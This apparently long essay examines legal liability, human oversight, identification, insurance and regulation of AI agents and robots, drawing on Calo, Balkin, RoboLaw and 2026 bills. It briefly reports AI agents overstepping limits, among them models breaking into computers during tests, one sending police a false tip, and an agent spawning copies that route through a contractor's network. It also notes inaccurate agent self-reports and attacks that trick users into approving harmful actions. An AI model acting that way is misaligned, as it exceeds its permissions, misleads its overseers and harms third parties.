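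Baum, Kiener and colleagues (*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, 2026) think step-by-step approval is the wrong model for agents. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she has to approve every reply, she might as well have no agent. If she only reviews the overall pattern every month, she will notice a breach of confidence too late. They propose that she set rules before the agent starts, including when it must stop and ask her, and that she later inspect what it did and improve the rules.

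This would help the heating company's employee if her employer wrote the rules. Software could block any command that would turn off the heating during a frost, and send her only the 40 or so cases a day that need human judgement. At ten minutes each, they would take her about six hours and forty minutes.

Baum and colleagues also argue that the person who sets the rules must answer for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had an opportunity to take precautions. Answering here means giving an account to those affected, not necessarily paying them. If companies ignore this distinction, a customer who ticks a few boxes on a settings page could become responsible for everything the agent does later. Baum and colleagues reduce that danger by separating the ways such an arrangement can fail. If the person who set the rules wrote a clear one and the agent ignored it, the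 failure was one of compliance, and the agent's builders are the obvious ones to explain it.

### When the supervisor is at fault

Human supervisors sometimes deserve the blame. Vasquez was watching television, and the lawyers in *Mata* did not read the cases they cited. If the law excused everyone who works with an automated system, supervisors would have less reason to pay attention. Elish's concept of the crumple zone does not require excusing everyone, because it describes blame that exceeds a person's control. Applying it means finding out how much control the person had.

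Elish's cases suggest four questions about a supervisor's responsibility. Did the supervisor have the information she needed, in a form she could use? Did she have enough time to use it? Could she stop the machine without being penalized? Who chose the arrangement, including the number of approvals, the display and the permissions? The first three answers show whether the supervisor could have prevented the harm, and the fourth shows who else could have. Elish similarly told MIT Technology Review that regulators should consider whether the role safety drivers are asked to play is reasonable.

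The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information, and the Air France pilots had little time and confusing information. Vasquez had enough time and information to watch the road, and the authority to brake, but Uber chose the arrangement. The lawyers in *Mata* had all the information, time and authority they needed, and they chose the arrangement themselves.

Whether the heating company is to blame for choosing this arrangement depends partly on what better supervision would cost. Suppose one in 100 of the 240 unusual commands each day would burst a pipe and cause $2,000 of damage. The expected damage is $4,800 a day. One employee, at $30 an hour, costs $240 a day. If her two-minute glances catch 5% of the bad commands, she prevents $240 of damage. Five employees cost $1,200, and if their ten-minute reviews catch 40%, they prevent $1,920. Hiring four more people costs an extra $960 and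 prevents an extra $1,680 of damage. By the usual test of negligence, a reasonable company would hire them or find a cheaper precaution. These figures are invented, but a company can measure its own. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the supervisor catches them. If a company did this, found that its supervisor missed nine in ten and changed nothing, it would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the next burst pipe.

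The answers can change what each company pays. Suppose a householder sues both the heating company and the agent's developer over a $2,000 flood, in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. The employee's fault counts as the heating company's. If the developer persuades the jury that she was 80% to blame, the developer pays $400. If the jury learns that the developer's screen left out the frost warning and puts her share at 30%, the developer pays $1,400. The developer therefore saves $1,000 when the employee appears more careless, which is the legal equivalent of the protection Elish described.

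### Customers as supervisors

Pilots and nuclear operators are trained employees, but the supervisor of an AI agent is often a customer with no training and no employer to pay for her mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues observe that asking users for approval makes it harder to distinguish using a system from overseeing it. When a customer uses an agent to book a flight, for example, the deployer also expects her to check that the agent is acting safely.

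Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, apply the moral crumple zone to such a customer, whose AI travel agent books a non-refundable flight or a hotel in a dangerous area. They doubt that she can give informed consent to choices she does not understand. They also use the term for responsibility spread so thinly that nobody has it, which is nearly the opposite of what Elish meant. But diffuse responsibility can soon fall on the customer alone, because she has to bear the loss if the developer and the deployer can each blame somebody else.

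Her choice to use the agent weakens her case a little, but she did not choose what its confirmation screen shows. If the screen said "refundable" when the fare was not, her click is poor evidence that she accepted the risk. It is better evidence if the screen displayed the fare conditions in plain words above the button, because she had the information and as much time as she wanted. The log records the same "yes" in both cases, so a principal's normal duty to stand by authorised purchases should not settle whether she or the deployer bears the loss.

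Unlike the pilots of Flight 447, who had to contend with ice, customers may also have to deal with people who are trying to deceive them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes Google DeepMind research on possible attacks that would tire users into approving anything, or show them a harmless summary of a harmful action.

One advantage of agents over the older machines is that their logs are available within seconds, whereas searchers needed two years to recover Flight 447's recorders from the ocean floor. A log can show that an employee approved a payment after four seconds, which looks bad for her, but her employer looks bad too if the log shows she had another 200 waiting. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking review times to detect fatigue but warn that employers could use the same data to monitor and judge their staff.

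A log helps only if it is accurate and the person who needs it can get it. The pizza order shows that an agent's account of its actions may be wrong, so a useful log must also record what the website returned and what the user saw when she clicked. The deployer normally holds that record. A court can order the deployer to produce it, but few people will go to court over a $385 ticket. Deployers should automatically give customers a copy, including the confirmation screen, as a shop gives a receipt.

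## What changes when an agent can be copied and given almost any task?

A log can record what an agent did, but a claimant also has to find out which agent did it and who sent it. Lawyers who wrote about robots seldom worried about this, because they pictured a single object in one place, with an owner and a narrow job. A pedestrian who collides with a delivery robot can identify it on the spot. An AI agent may be one of a thousand copies that a company started that morning, and the same model may be booking a hotel for one customer while drafting a will for another.

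### Licence plates, dogs and employees

Proposals for robot licence plates relied on most of these assumptions. *License Plates for Drones?* (2013) recalls a conference working group that debated one by the technologist Joseph Lorenzo Hall. According to IAPP's *Could drone regulation find solutions in LED license plates*, engineering students at Berkeley programmed a drone's coloured lights to flash a unique pattern that anyone could decode with a phone camera. The drone maker DJI preferred a radio signal. Boing Boing's *DJI proposing "electronic license plates" for drones* (2017) explains that each drone would broadcast a code, which the authorities could use to look up its owner in a database closed to the public.

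Stanford CIS's *Why Making People Register Their Drones May Just Create More Problems* reproduces Calo's remarks on registration. He was comfortable with requiring companies, police and firefighters to register their drones, but warned that a registry "almost always has more information than is needed".

A licence plate works because it stays on the vehicle and the vehicle cannot be in two places at once. Arguments about self-defence also depend on the robot having a single body. According to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a person who reasonably fears harm from a robot may take proportionate steps to stop it, and may occasionally even shoot it down. Nobody can stop an AI agent that way if its owner can start another copy a second later.

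Lawyers also compared robots with animals, children and employees, who all have someone responsible for them. *Liability in Robotics* (Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues, 2010) used the comparison with animals, distinguishing dangerous robots from safe ones and suggesting bans or restrictions like those on dangerous dogs. Others compared robots with children, whose parents may be liable for careless supervision, or with employees, whose employers usually pay for their mistakes at work. Balkin suggested that courts might attribute a guilty mind to a robot, as a legal fiction, so that they could apply the rules on employers to its owner.

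When one copy of an agent erases a customer's photographs, the developer learns something about every copy, whereas a dog's owner learns only about that dog when it bites someone. The next victim of the agent therefore has a stronger argument that the developer was on notice, even if a different copy caused the harm. The developer may reply that it has since updated the model, so the earlier mistake came from a different version.

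### Special-purpose human beings

Balkin called robots and AI agents "special-purpose human beings". He meant that a machine takes over one human capacity, such as working, fighting or consoling, and leaves out the rest of the person. This was part of what he called the substitution effect. He thought this narrowness was often an advantage, since a robot carer never tires of its patient and a robot soldier does not come home traumatised.

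Calo also had a modest view of what machines would be able to do, but he thought that even ordinary improvements in robotics would unsettle the law "long before the advent of science fiction". He contrasted himself with Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and behavioural economics, who in 1965 described himself as radical about the technology and conservative about its consequences. Simon expected computers to do nearly everything people can do, in a world that would still look much the same.

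In a footnote, Calo gave a reason for doubting that machines would ever think like people. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that AI might never overcome the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out what else has changed when one thing changes. Someone who moves a cup knows without thinking that the tea has moved too and the wallpaper has not. A program has to work out which of its many stored facts to recheck, because it cannot recheck them all after every step. Calo acknowledged that Fodor's work was contested.

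General-purpose models have since made this doubt look misplaced, at least in practice. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists AI systems that planned and hosted a live event, beat video games they had not specifically trained for, and finished programming tasks that take an expert nearly five hours. By late 2026, agents often completed programming tasks that would take a person at least a day. The unwelcome results were just as varied. Claude models, which Anthropic sells as general assistants, broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip.

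Agents now handle much of the frame problem in everyday work. When the flight-booking agent read that a "flexible" fare was not refundable, it dropped its plan and went back to the list. But agents still sometimes miss consequences that most people would see at once. An agent might, for example, delete the only copy of a family archive to free up disk space.

Calo's caution barely weakened his arguments about liability, which required only that machines sometimes surprise their makers. Balkin's phrase fits today's agents less well. The model in an AI agent has no special purpose until a deployer gives it one through instructions and permissions, and the deployer can change that purpose in an afternoon. A regulator can test a lawnmower for everything it is likely to do, but has to test a general model for each use, or at least for each combination of tools a deployer connects to it.

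### Early exceptions

Both writers saw that robots would not always be separate machines. Calo discussed *cloud robotics*, in which a robot relies on distant computers for extra abilities or even its core functions. He cited the roboticist James Kuffner, who imagined robots adding what they learned to a shared database so that other robots could learn from it.

Balkin, who already worried about unnoticed updates, imagined driverless cars as one giant network, constantly exchanging information about road conditions. He expected the most useful systems to work this way. But in both accounts each machine still had its own body, so anyone could count the cars.

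Calo came closest to the problem of copying in a thought experiment he called the "Copy or Vote Paradox". He started from a scenario by the legal scholar James Boyle, in which an AI announces that it is self-aware and nobody can prove otherwise. Boyle asked whether people could still shut it down. In Calo's version, the machine has also read *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), in which the Supreme Court described procreation as a basic civil right. It claims the right to reproduce, which it can do only by copying itself. The copies then want to count towards representation in Congress and, eventually, to vote.

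A being that can vote and copy itself without limit would soon outvote everyone else. Society would have to deny it either reproduction or the vote, although both are fundamental rights. Calo used the paradox to criticise scholars who addressed one manageable question about conscious machines and ignored the rest. He then put conscious machines aside and returned to robots that companies might soon sell.

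Copying causes trouble even if the machine is not conscious and claims no rights. Many rules depend on counting people. A shop may limit each customer to one discounted television, and a government agency may consider how many people object to a plan. Somebody with an AI agent can start 500 sessions and send 500 differently worded objections. This problem is easier to solve than Calo's paradox because the agency can count the human and ignore the copies, but it first has to discover that all 500 objections came from the same person.

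### How many agents are there?

A travel company has 1,000 customers online, each in a session with its booking agent. Each session starts two *sub-agents*, one to compare hotels and one to pay. Every session and sub-agent runs on the same model, which the developer updates remotely that night.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four things that people confuse when they talk about an agent's identity. The *model* is the trained system. The *agent* is that model configured with particular instructions, tools and login details. A *workload* is a single running process. *Delegated* identity concerns what a person or organisation has authorised the software to do. By these definitions, the travel company has one model, one agent, 3,000 workloads and authority from 1,000 customers.

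Each way of counting agents matters for a different legal question. A claim that the model was defective concerns all 3,000 processes. A claim that the company gave the payment tool too much freedom concerns how the company configured the tool. Working out which process paid for the wrong room means checking the workload, and working out who owes the hotel money means checking what the customer authorised.

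The nightly update changes only the model. A customer who lost money on Tuesday needs evidence about the version that ran that day, which the company may no longer be running on Wednesday. So the company should record which version handled each transaction, and the developer should keep old versions long enough for an expert to test them.

In a more complicated story from Arbel and colleagues, a man lets an agent on his phone improve his home Internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The log records a version of the agent that nobody admits to running, and the cheap agents no longer exist.

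Arbel and colleagues distinguish *thin* identity, which links an AI's action to a responsible human, from *thick* identity, which would sort AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law could penalise the AI itself. They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to illustrate the difficulty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did. Copies of a model might resemble either pair of twins, and the right penalty depends on which pair they resemble.

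Arbel and colleagues' solution is the *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and an action would count as the company's only if it carried its digital certificate. They expect the AIs in charge to guard the company's money and to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, and the survivors would be coherent enough to respond to the threat of damages.

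The link to a human owner would be useful now. The rest of the plan depends on agents caring what happens to the company's money, and Kolt's account of agency law gives reason to doubt that they would. Arbel and colleagues answer that any system that pursues goals will respond to costs, and they have built a simulation in which language models react to changing legal penalties. The simulation is some evidence for their view, but a model that reacts to an immediate penalty may still ignore a lawsuit filed a year after its session ends. Until someone shows that agents respond to such distant penalties, courts have more to gain from finding the owner than from trying to deter the agent.

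### What an identifier would identify

Engineers are still arguing about how to identify agents. The subject came up repeatedly at a late 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the Internet. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) asks why anyone wants to identify agents at all and how doing so would affect the people behind them. Calo's warning about drone registries applies here, since a permanent record of someone's agents could reveal a great deal about that person.

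Estonia plans to tie the identity to a person. Stan (2026) reports in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* that the prime minister, Kristen Michal, announced ID numbers for AI assistants in June 2026, so that people would not have to give an assistant access to all their "rights, services, and data". Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation* that the design under discussion is more modest than the legal rights for bots that some newspapers inferred from the announcement. A resident would get a second code, probably beginning with 9, separate from her own but linked to it. She could use it for dozens of agents and replace them whenever she liked.

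Ilves compares this with how Estonian accountants work. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, with limited rights the company has granted her, so the tax office knows who she is and what she may do. Under the Estonian plan, the hotel in the earlier $900 booking could likewise have known it was dealing with an agent rather than the user.

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees identification codes for companies, would instead link an agent to a verified organisation. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) describes the foundation's proposal for payments, which would also show what the agent may do and for how long. The proposal suits a company's purchasing agent better than a consumer's.

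Other proposals identify the software. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats each deployment as a separate unit and records its model version, tools, login details, responsible owner and when that configuration was in use. The same product could therefore have one profile in a test environment and another when it can move real money. By contrast, *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) argues that an agent should remain recognisable when it moves to another device or session. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, separately defines the provider, the model, the running instance and the person who delegated the task, along with the chain of delegation between them.

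An identifier also has to show whether an agent is still fit for use. *AgentHub* (2025) proposes a registry that would mark agents as active, deprecated, retired or revoked, with dates and reasons. A shop could then refuse an agent that its developer had withdrawn the day before.

Governments are moving at different speeds on identifying AI agents. In June 2026, China published a national standard for connecting agents, with rules on identity codes and a unified system for managing them (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). In the United States, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies had no unified way to establish an agent's identity (PYMNTS, 2026, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*). Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities,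 while 45.6% run them on shared keys. A log from a shared key may show that one of a company's agents made a payment, but not which one.

Even a perfect identifier would not control what copies do together. Otsuka and colleagues explain that an agent delegating its authority should pass on the same powers or fewer. But if a user lets her agent spend $500, and the agent gives each of two sub-agents a $500 limit, the sub-agents can spend $1,000 together even though neither has more authority than the original. The limit has to apply to a shared budget, and the payment system has to check the remaining balance before each purchase.

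Someone harmed by an agent needs it to have at least two kinds of identity. One links the agent to a person or company she might sue, and the other links it to a record of its deployment, which helps her show what went wrong. Keeping the same identity through every change of model would be convenient for customers, but it could mislead a court about whether today's agent behaves like last year's.

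### A thousand failures on one day

Copying also changes what harm costs to insure. An insurer covers 1,000 machines, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, and each failure costs $10,000. The average is easy to work out:

1,000 × 0.001 = 1 failure a day

If the machines fail independently, none fail on about 37% of days, and more than five fail on the same day only about once every four or five years. The insurer can expect about 365 failures a year, and in 95% of years there will be between roughly 328 and 402. If it charges $4,000 a machine, it collects $4 million and usually pays out between $3.3 million and $4 million.

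The insurer faces a different risk if the machines are replaced with 1,000 copies of one agent that share a single flaw. Each day there is a 0.1% chance that something triggers the flaw and every copy fails. The average is still one failure a day, but on 999 days out of 1,000 nothing happens, and on the remaining day the insurer owes $10 million. It pays nothing in about 69% of years, at least $10 million in the other 31%, and at least $20 million in about 5% of all years. The same $4 million premium would be enough over several decades, but the insurer could go bankrupt in its first month.

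Insurers normally reduce risk by selling more policies, because yearly claims from 10,000 independent machines are more predictable as a share of premiums than claims from a few. But 10,000 copies of the flawed agent can all fail on the same day, causing $100 million in losses.

A bad update can reach every copy of an agent overnight, and one malicious web page can mislead all the copies that visit it. Physical machines can share flaws too, which is why carmakers recall whole models, but faulty brakes in one model usually fail on different roads over months or years.

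Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thought insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of linked claims at once, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. A report he co-wrote compares the danger with terrorism insurance after 11 September 2001, when insured losses of more than $40 billion led insurers to restrict cover until governments agreed to share the risk. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that some in the industry think such warnings may be overstated, and that AIUC stands to benefit from them because it has an interest in selling specialist AI cover.

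Insurers are already protecting themselves against claims over generative AI. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policies introduced an exclusion for it in general liability cover, according to the law firm Fenwick. In a white paper, Privcore sorts the harms from generative AI by the number, size and correlation of the claims, and concludes that insurers can probably cover some categories, but that large numbers of expensive claims arriving together may fail the usual tests of insurability.

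Simultaneous failures are a problem for Karnow's registry, which would have compensated victims from premiums. The premium of 4 cents a booking worked because overspending was rare and steady. If a faulty update made an agent overspend by $400 on each of 100,000 bookings in one day, the registry would owe $40 million, as much as it would collect in premiums on a billion bookings. Strict liability would have a similar problem, because a company can spread a steady cost over its customers much more easily than a sudden one.

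Companies can limit the damage. If a deployer updates 10 of its 1,000 agents first, a flaw that appears immediately will cause 10 failures. Dividing the agents evenly between two models with unrelated flaws would make mass failures twice as frequent but half as large, which an insurer could more easily survive. This requires enough different models to choose from. Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* cites a European Systemic Risk Board study that raises concerns about dependence on a small number of AI providers.

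### When the model gets a body

Some of the old assumptions hold again when a language model controls a robot. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics, a version of its Gemini model that turns camera images and a request in ordinary language into robot movements. Such a robot is in one place, it has an owner, and the economic loss rule does not apply if it breaks someone's wrist.

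Licence plates for robots are returning as well. In June 2026 a Chinese standards committee published rules that give every humanoid robot a permanent 29-character code, according to a report for the state news agency Xinhua (Zhou 2026, *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*). More than 100 companies had already registered over 28,000 robots. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee, said that without reliable data it is hard to tell after an accident whether the user misused the robot or the product was defective. A repairer who replaces a key part must have permission, link the code to the robot again and repeat the tests.

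That procedure suits a machine whose behaviour depends on its parts. A remote update to the model may change the robot's behaviour far more than a new arm would, so the record needs to include the software version as well as the code on the body. The robot's job is also no longer narrow, since the same humanoid might sort parcels in the morning and serve popcorn at night.

A fleet of delivery robots running on one model would combine the physical injuries that worried Calo with the correlated failures that worry insurers. A bad update might injure a hundred pedestrians on different streets in the same morning. Each could read the identifying code on the robot that hit her, and all the codes would lead to the same software.

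## Did governments build the institutions robot lawyers asked for?

If one faulty update made delivery robots injure a hundred pedestrians in a morning, some public body would have to examine the software. The US Department of Transportation faced a similar task in 2010, after Toyota customers alleged that sudden acceleration had caused deaths and injuries. Its road safety agency found that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal. Congress also wanted it to look for electronic causes, but the agency lacked the expertise to analyse the software, so the department borrowed engineers from NASA. They took ten months to clear Toyota's software, according to Stanford CIS. But in 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert criticised the car's throttle control.

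In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, Calo (2014) used the Toyota inquiry to argue that the government needed its own robotics experts. He had earlier proposed protecting the makers of open robots from some lawsuits. In Europe, the RoboLaw research project recommended separate rules for different kinds of robot. By December 2026, governments had built many institutions for AI, but few resembled these proposals.

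### A commission that would only advise

Calo thought American policy on robots was "hopelessly piecemeal". In 2011 Nevada passed the first driverless car law, but its definition of an autonomous vehicle was so broad that it included ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance. The state had to replace it. The Federal Communications Commission had spent ten years considering radios that choose their own frequency. By contrast, some critics thought the Food and Drug Administration had approved robotic surgery too readily by treating it like keyhole surgery.

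Calo's commission would have been small, with a handful of engineers working alongside lawyers and policy experts. It would have funded research, advised state and local lawmakers, and filed briefs in court cases that centered on complicated software. It would also have advised other agencies, such as the Department of Transportation on driverless cars and the Securities and Exchange Commission on high-speed trading. It would not have made rules or punished anybody, at least at first, because he thought a general enforcement regime would harm such a young industry.

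He pointed out that new technologies had often led to new agencies. Radio led to the Federal Radio Commission, which became the Federal Communications Commission, and trains led to the Federal Railroad Administration. These precedents show that Congress will create an agency for a single technology, but they don't support a purely advisory agency, because the Radio Commission decided who could broadcast and the Railroad Administration enforces safety rules.

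One objection was that existing bodies could do the work of a robotics commission. *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (Robohub, 2014) complained that Calo had ignored several federal robotics programmes. Sector regulators also have knowledge that a robotics commission would lack. Aviation officials, for example, understand crowded airspace whether or not a pilot is on board. Calo conceded that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, among others, could hold the expertise. He still preferred a new body, because he thought one that normally dealt only with standards would be an awkward adviser to everyone else.

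Another objection was *capture*, the tendency of some agencies to serve the companies they oversee. Calo accepted the danger but said it had little to do with robotics. He dismissed the link too quickly, because a commission that recruited from a small industry and also promoted it would be unusually vulnerable to capture. Companies gain less, though, from capturing an agency that grants no licences.

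Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* cited bureaucratic precedent to dispute Calo's assurance that the commission would only advise. Sceptics had some reason for suspicion, because Calo wanted "the kernel of an agency" that could eventually regulate.

The novelist Cory Doctorow doubted that robots needed their own law, because he could not think of a legal principle that would suit a robot but not a computer. Calo replied that robots have bodies, but added that the government would need the same experts even if Doctorow was right. Calo's list of problems for the commission already included trading programs, so the commission could have taken up AI agents without changing its purpose.

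### Immunity for open robots

In *Open Robotics*, Calo (2011) worried that liability would discourage open robots, which have no fixed purpose, run anyone's software and accept new parts. A closed robot, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has one function and runs only its maker's software. Calo expected open robots to improve faster, as personal computers had, because outsiders could invent uses for them. But if a robot running someone else's program hurt a person, the victim might sue the manufacturer whatever the cause, so investors might prefer closed robots.

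Calo wanted Congress to block suits against robot manufacturers when an injury resulted from how the owner chose to use the robot, from software somebody else wrote, or from the owner's changes to the hardware. If an owner ran another company's gardening program and the robot broke a neighbour's fence, neither the owner nor the neighbour could sue the manufacturer unless the robot's own design was clearly to blame. Calo did not extend the immunity to software companies, which can better anticipate how people will use a program written for a particular purpose.

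His models were Section 230 and a 2005 law that protects gun makers from most suits over what criminals do with their guns. He rejected blanket immunity because it would remove one incentive to build safe robots. Some evidence weighs against that worry. Andrea Bertolini, a member of the RoboLaw project, noted in Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014) that accidents did not increase after Congress limited suits against the makers of small aircraft in 1994.

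Calo also suggested insurance for owners, because immunity might leave victims with a claim only against an owner who could not pay. The amount of cover would depend on the robot's strength, mobility, autonomy and job, so a robot that guarded a house would need more than a companion robot. He recognised that an owner might buy minimal cover and later add a dangerous part. He also thought Congress might end the immunity once the industry had matured.

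Congress never passed such a law. Several states, including Nevada, Florida and Michigan, adopted a narrow version for cars. It protects a car's manufacturer from liability when someone else makes the car driverless and the conversion causes harm.

### RoboLaw's four machines

RoboLaw brought together lawyers, engineers and philosophers from 2012 to 2014. It cost €1.9 million, of which the European Commission paid €1.4 million, according to Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014). The researchers declined to write one law for all robots. Bertolini argued that "robot" was a word from science fiction and covered machines with too little in common. He also argued that a machine's ability to learn or work unsupervised did not by itself justify new rules, and that lawmakers should first ask how existing law would affect each product.

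The project studied driverless cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots. RoboLaw's *Final Report Summary* explains that European law covered the safety of surgical robots but not surgeons' ability to operate them, so the project recommended special training, an exam and a European certificate. For driverless cars, it suggested considering Sweden's insurance system, in which people injured in a car claim from that car's insurer regardless of fault. The market for prostheses was small, and Bertolini feared that strict liability would stop companies from making them. He suggested a no-fault compensation scheme as one alternative.

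RoboLaw counted "softbots", or autonomous software agents, as part of its field, but none of the four studies was about one.

The project presented its guidelines at the European Parliament in September 2014. The Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is best known for suggesting electronic persons, but it also asked the European Commission to consider an agency for robotics and AI. Like Calo's commission, this agency would have given other public bodies technical and legal expertise. The European Commission did not set up a robotics agency.

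### The AI Act and the missing directive

The European Union instead passed the AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024. It bans a few practices and imposes duties on high-risk systems. These include AI for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products the EU already regulates, such as lifts. The Act also sets rules for general-purpose models. Developers have extra duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

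Only the Act's rules for regulated products depend on a physical object. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even though it cannot touch anyone, because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The flight-booking agent would probably not be high-risk, but the model inside it would probably count as general-purpose. The high-risk list partly preserves RoboLaw's case-by-case method, but it mostly sorts systems by use rather than by type of machine.

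The Commission's AI Office, created in 2024, has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin the same month, but amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date applies to surgical robots, which RoboLaw studied in 2014. The postponed duties include Article 14's requirement that people be able to supervise the system.

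The EU also abandoned a proposal that would have helped people sue when an AI system harmed them. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would still have required fault but made cases easier to prove. Suppose a woman suspects that a hiring program rejected her because of her age. A court could have ordered the employer or the developer to disclose evidence about the program. If she then showed that one of them had breached a duty meant to prevent such harm, the court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the program's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The new product liability rules don't cover discrimination alone, so she must rely on other law. European regulators now have more power over AI developers than people harmed by AI systems do.

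### Testing institutes and three American bills

The existing bodies most like Calo's commission are the government institutes that test AI models. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023. The American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, which Calo had considered and passed over. These institutes do much of what he wanted, because they employ technical experts and advise the rest of government. But they concentrate on what the most advanced models might do, such as break into computer systems, so a judge deciding whether an AI booking agent is a product will mostly have to rely on the experts the two sides hire.

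Congress is considering much stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law, for a regulator in the Commerce Department. All three would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bipartisan bill with duties that varied with developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covered only the largest developers and most advanced models, and required audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards.

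Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is much closer to the old Radio Commission's licensing than Calo's own proposal was. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would leave the testing to independent organisations.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and CAISI could require limits on how fast the models' capabilities grew. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's three sponsors, said that "no industry gets to police itself" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency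 orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, or about July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

All three bills apply based on how advanced a model is, and sometimes also on the size of its developer, regardless of whether the model controls a robot. They address physical harm only as one form a catastrophe might take, along with attacks on computer systems.

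This focus leaves out most of the losses that agents cause. A regulator may never notice a cheap agent that books the wrong hotel or lets a pipe freeze. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering such harm because, according to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If that means liability without fault, developers could no longer argue that nobody had foreseen the action. But the hotel guest might still have no claim, because she is the agent's user and not a third party.

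Calo called for patience with enforcement, but many campaigners no longer want to wait. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding standards and compulsory independent audits, citing that summer's incidents with AI agents. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

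The stronger a regulator is, the more companies gain by influencing it. Companies are already trying to shape the law that would create one. In 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

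Each way of testing models also carries its own risk of capture. An auditor paid by the developer may hesitate to fail a good customer. A government evaluator who spends months inside a company may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. Government evaluators are the better choice if Congress pays them well and restricts moves to the companies they evaluate, because they don't depend on those companies for next year's contract.

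### Do open-weight models deserve immunity?

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the billions of numbers set during training, so anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. Such a model is much like Calo's open platform, since it has no fixed purpose and users can alter it. But the developer cannot monitor, update or take back the copies people have downloaded.

The argument for protecting these developers starts from that lack of control. Technology Liberation Front's *A Section 230 for the “Makers” Movement* (2016) argued that when people misuse a general-purpose technology, it almost always makes more sense to hold those users responsible than the maker. A university that gives a model away also cannot raise its price to cover the cost of lawsuits. If it faced a claim over every altered copy, it would probably stop publishing, which is what Calo feared would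 happen to open robots. The public would also lose out, because outside researchers can examine an open model closely, a clinic can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and a wider choice of models makes it less likely that every agent fails at the same time.

Opponents can answer that the developer gave up control voluntarily, and that publishing a model can itself be careless. Calo was writing about household machines that "generally lack the capacity for devastation". An owner who modifies a robot might break a fence, but someone who strips the safeguards from a model can post the altered version online, where thousands of strangers can use it to attack computer systems. A robot maker that discovers a flaw can recall its machines, while a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The insurance half of Calo's plan also fails, because no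 insurer can set a premium for an anonymous download.

His legal models fit imperfectly for similar reasons. A website can delete a harmful post when somebody complains. Gun makers can't call back a gun, but American law requires them to put serial numbers on their guns, and licensed dealers must run background checks on most buyers.

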